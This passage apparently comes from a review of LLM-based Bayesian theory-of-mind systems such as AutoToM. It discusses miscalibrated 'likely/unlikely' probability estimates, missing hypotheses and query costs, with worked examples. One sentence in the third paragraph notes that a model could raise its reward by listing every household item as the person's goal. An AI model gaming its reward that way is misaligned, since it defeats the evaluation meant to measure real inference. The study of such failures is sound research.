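Inversion improves a model's inferences only if its predictions are good. In MovieWorld, GPT-4o often predicted that Alex would wait 90 minutes for no apparent reason, and inverting those predictions would have carried the mistake into its inferences about his tastes. Better information can matter more than inversion. In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) added a record of what each character had seen or heard to a system of this type. In stories where someone moves an object unseen, the system's accuracy about beliefs rose from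 22% to 99%. Even without the record, it had correctly identified the object's real location in every case.

AutoToM's estimates are also not quite probabilities. They come from prompting GPT-4o to answer whether an action is "likely" or "unlikely", and some prompts include an instruction to count anything possible as likely. Suppose John likes both apples and oranges, and the baskets of each are equally far away. He could go to the apples, but he would do so only half the time. If GPT-4o scores this action at 0.9, the same as for someone who likes only apples, the two hypotheses come out equally probable. With the correct figure of 0.5, the probability that he likes only apples would be 0.64.

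Hypotheses that allow almost any action are therefore scored too highly. Zhang, Lu and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a model could raise its reward by listing every item in the house as part of the person's goal. They prevent this by having the evaluator give implausible goals a low prior. Gelpí and colleagues address the problem more directly by rescaling the estimates so that the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1.

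Bayes' rule can't reveal that a hypothesis is missing, because the probabilities of the listed ones always add up to 1. Suppose the prior probability that Mara planned to meet a friend at the far cafe is 0.1, and the probability that she would go there if so is 0.95. Adding this hypothesis, and reducing the other priors so that the total is still 1, lowers the probability that she prefers the cake from 0.77 to 0.58. Doering and colleagues fixed the list in advance for their simulated pedestrians, so their system can't infer a desire outside its six categories. Multiple-choice tests hide this weakness because the correct answer is always among the options.

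Longer lists of hypotheses require more queries. Gelpí and colleagues query the model separately for each hypothesis at each step, so 20 hypotheses and four steps take 80 queries. Tracking several mental variables multiplies the number of combinations. AutoToM drops unlikely hypotheses early, which reduces the queries per question from about 44 to 27. In its designers' household test, it sped up the task by 27.7%, compared with 6.8% for GPT-4o. However, Zhang, Lu and colleagues left it out of their helper experiments because it was too slow for real-time use.
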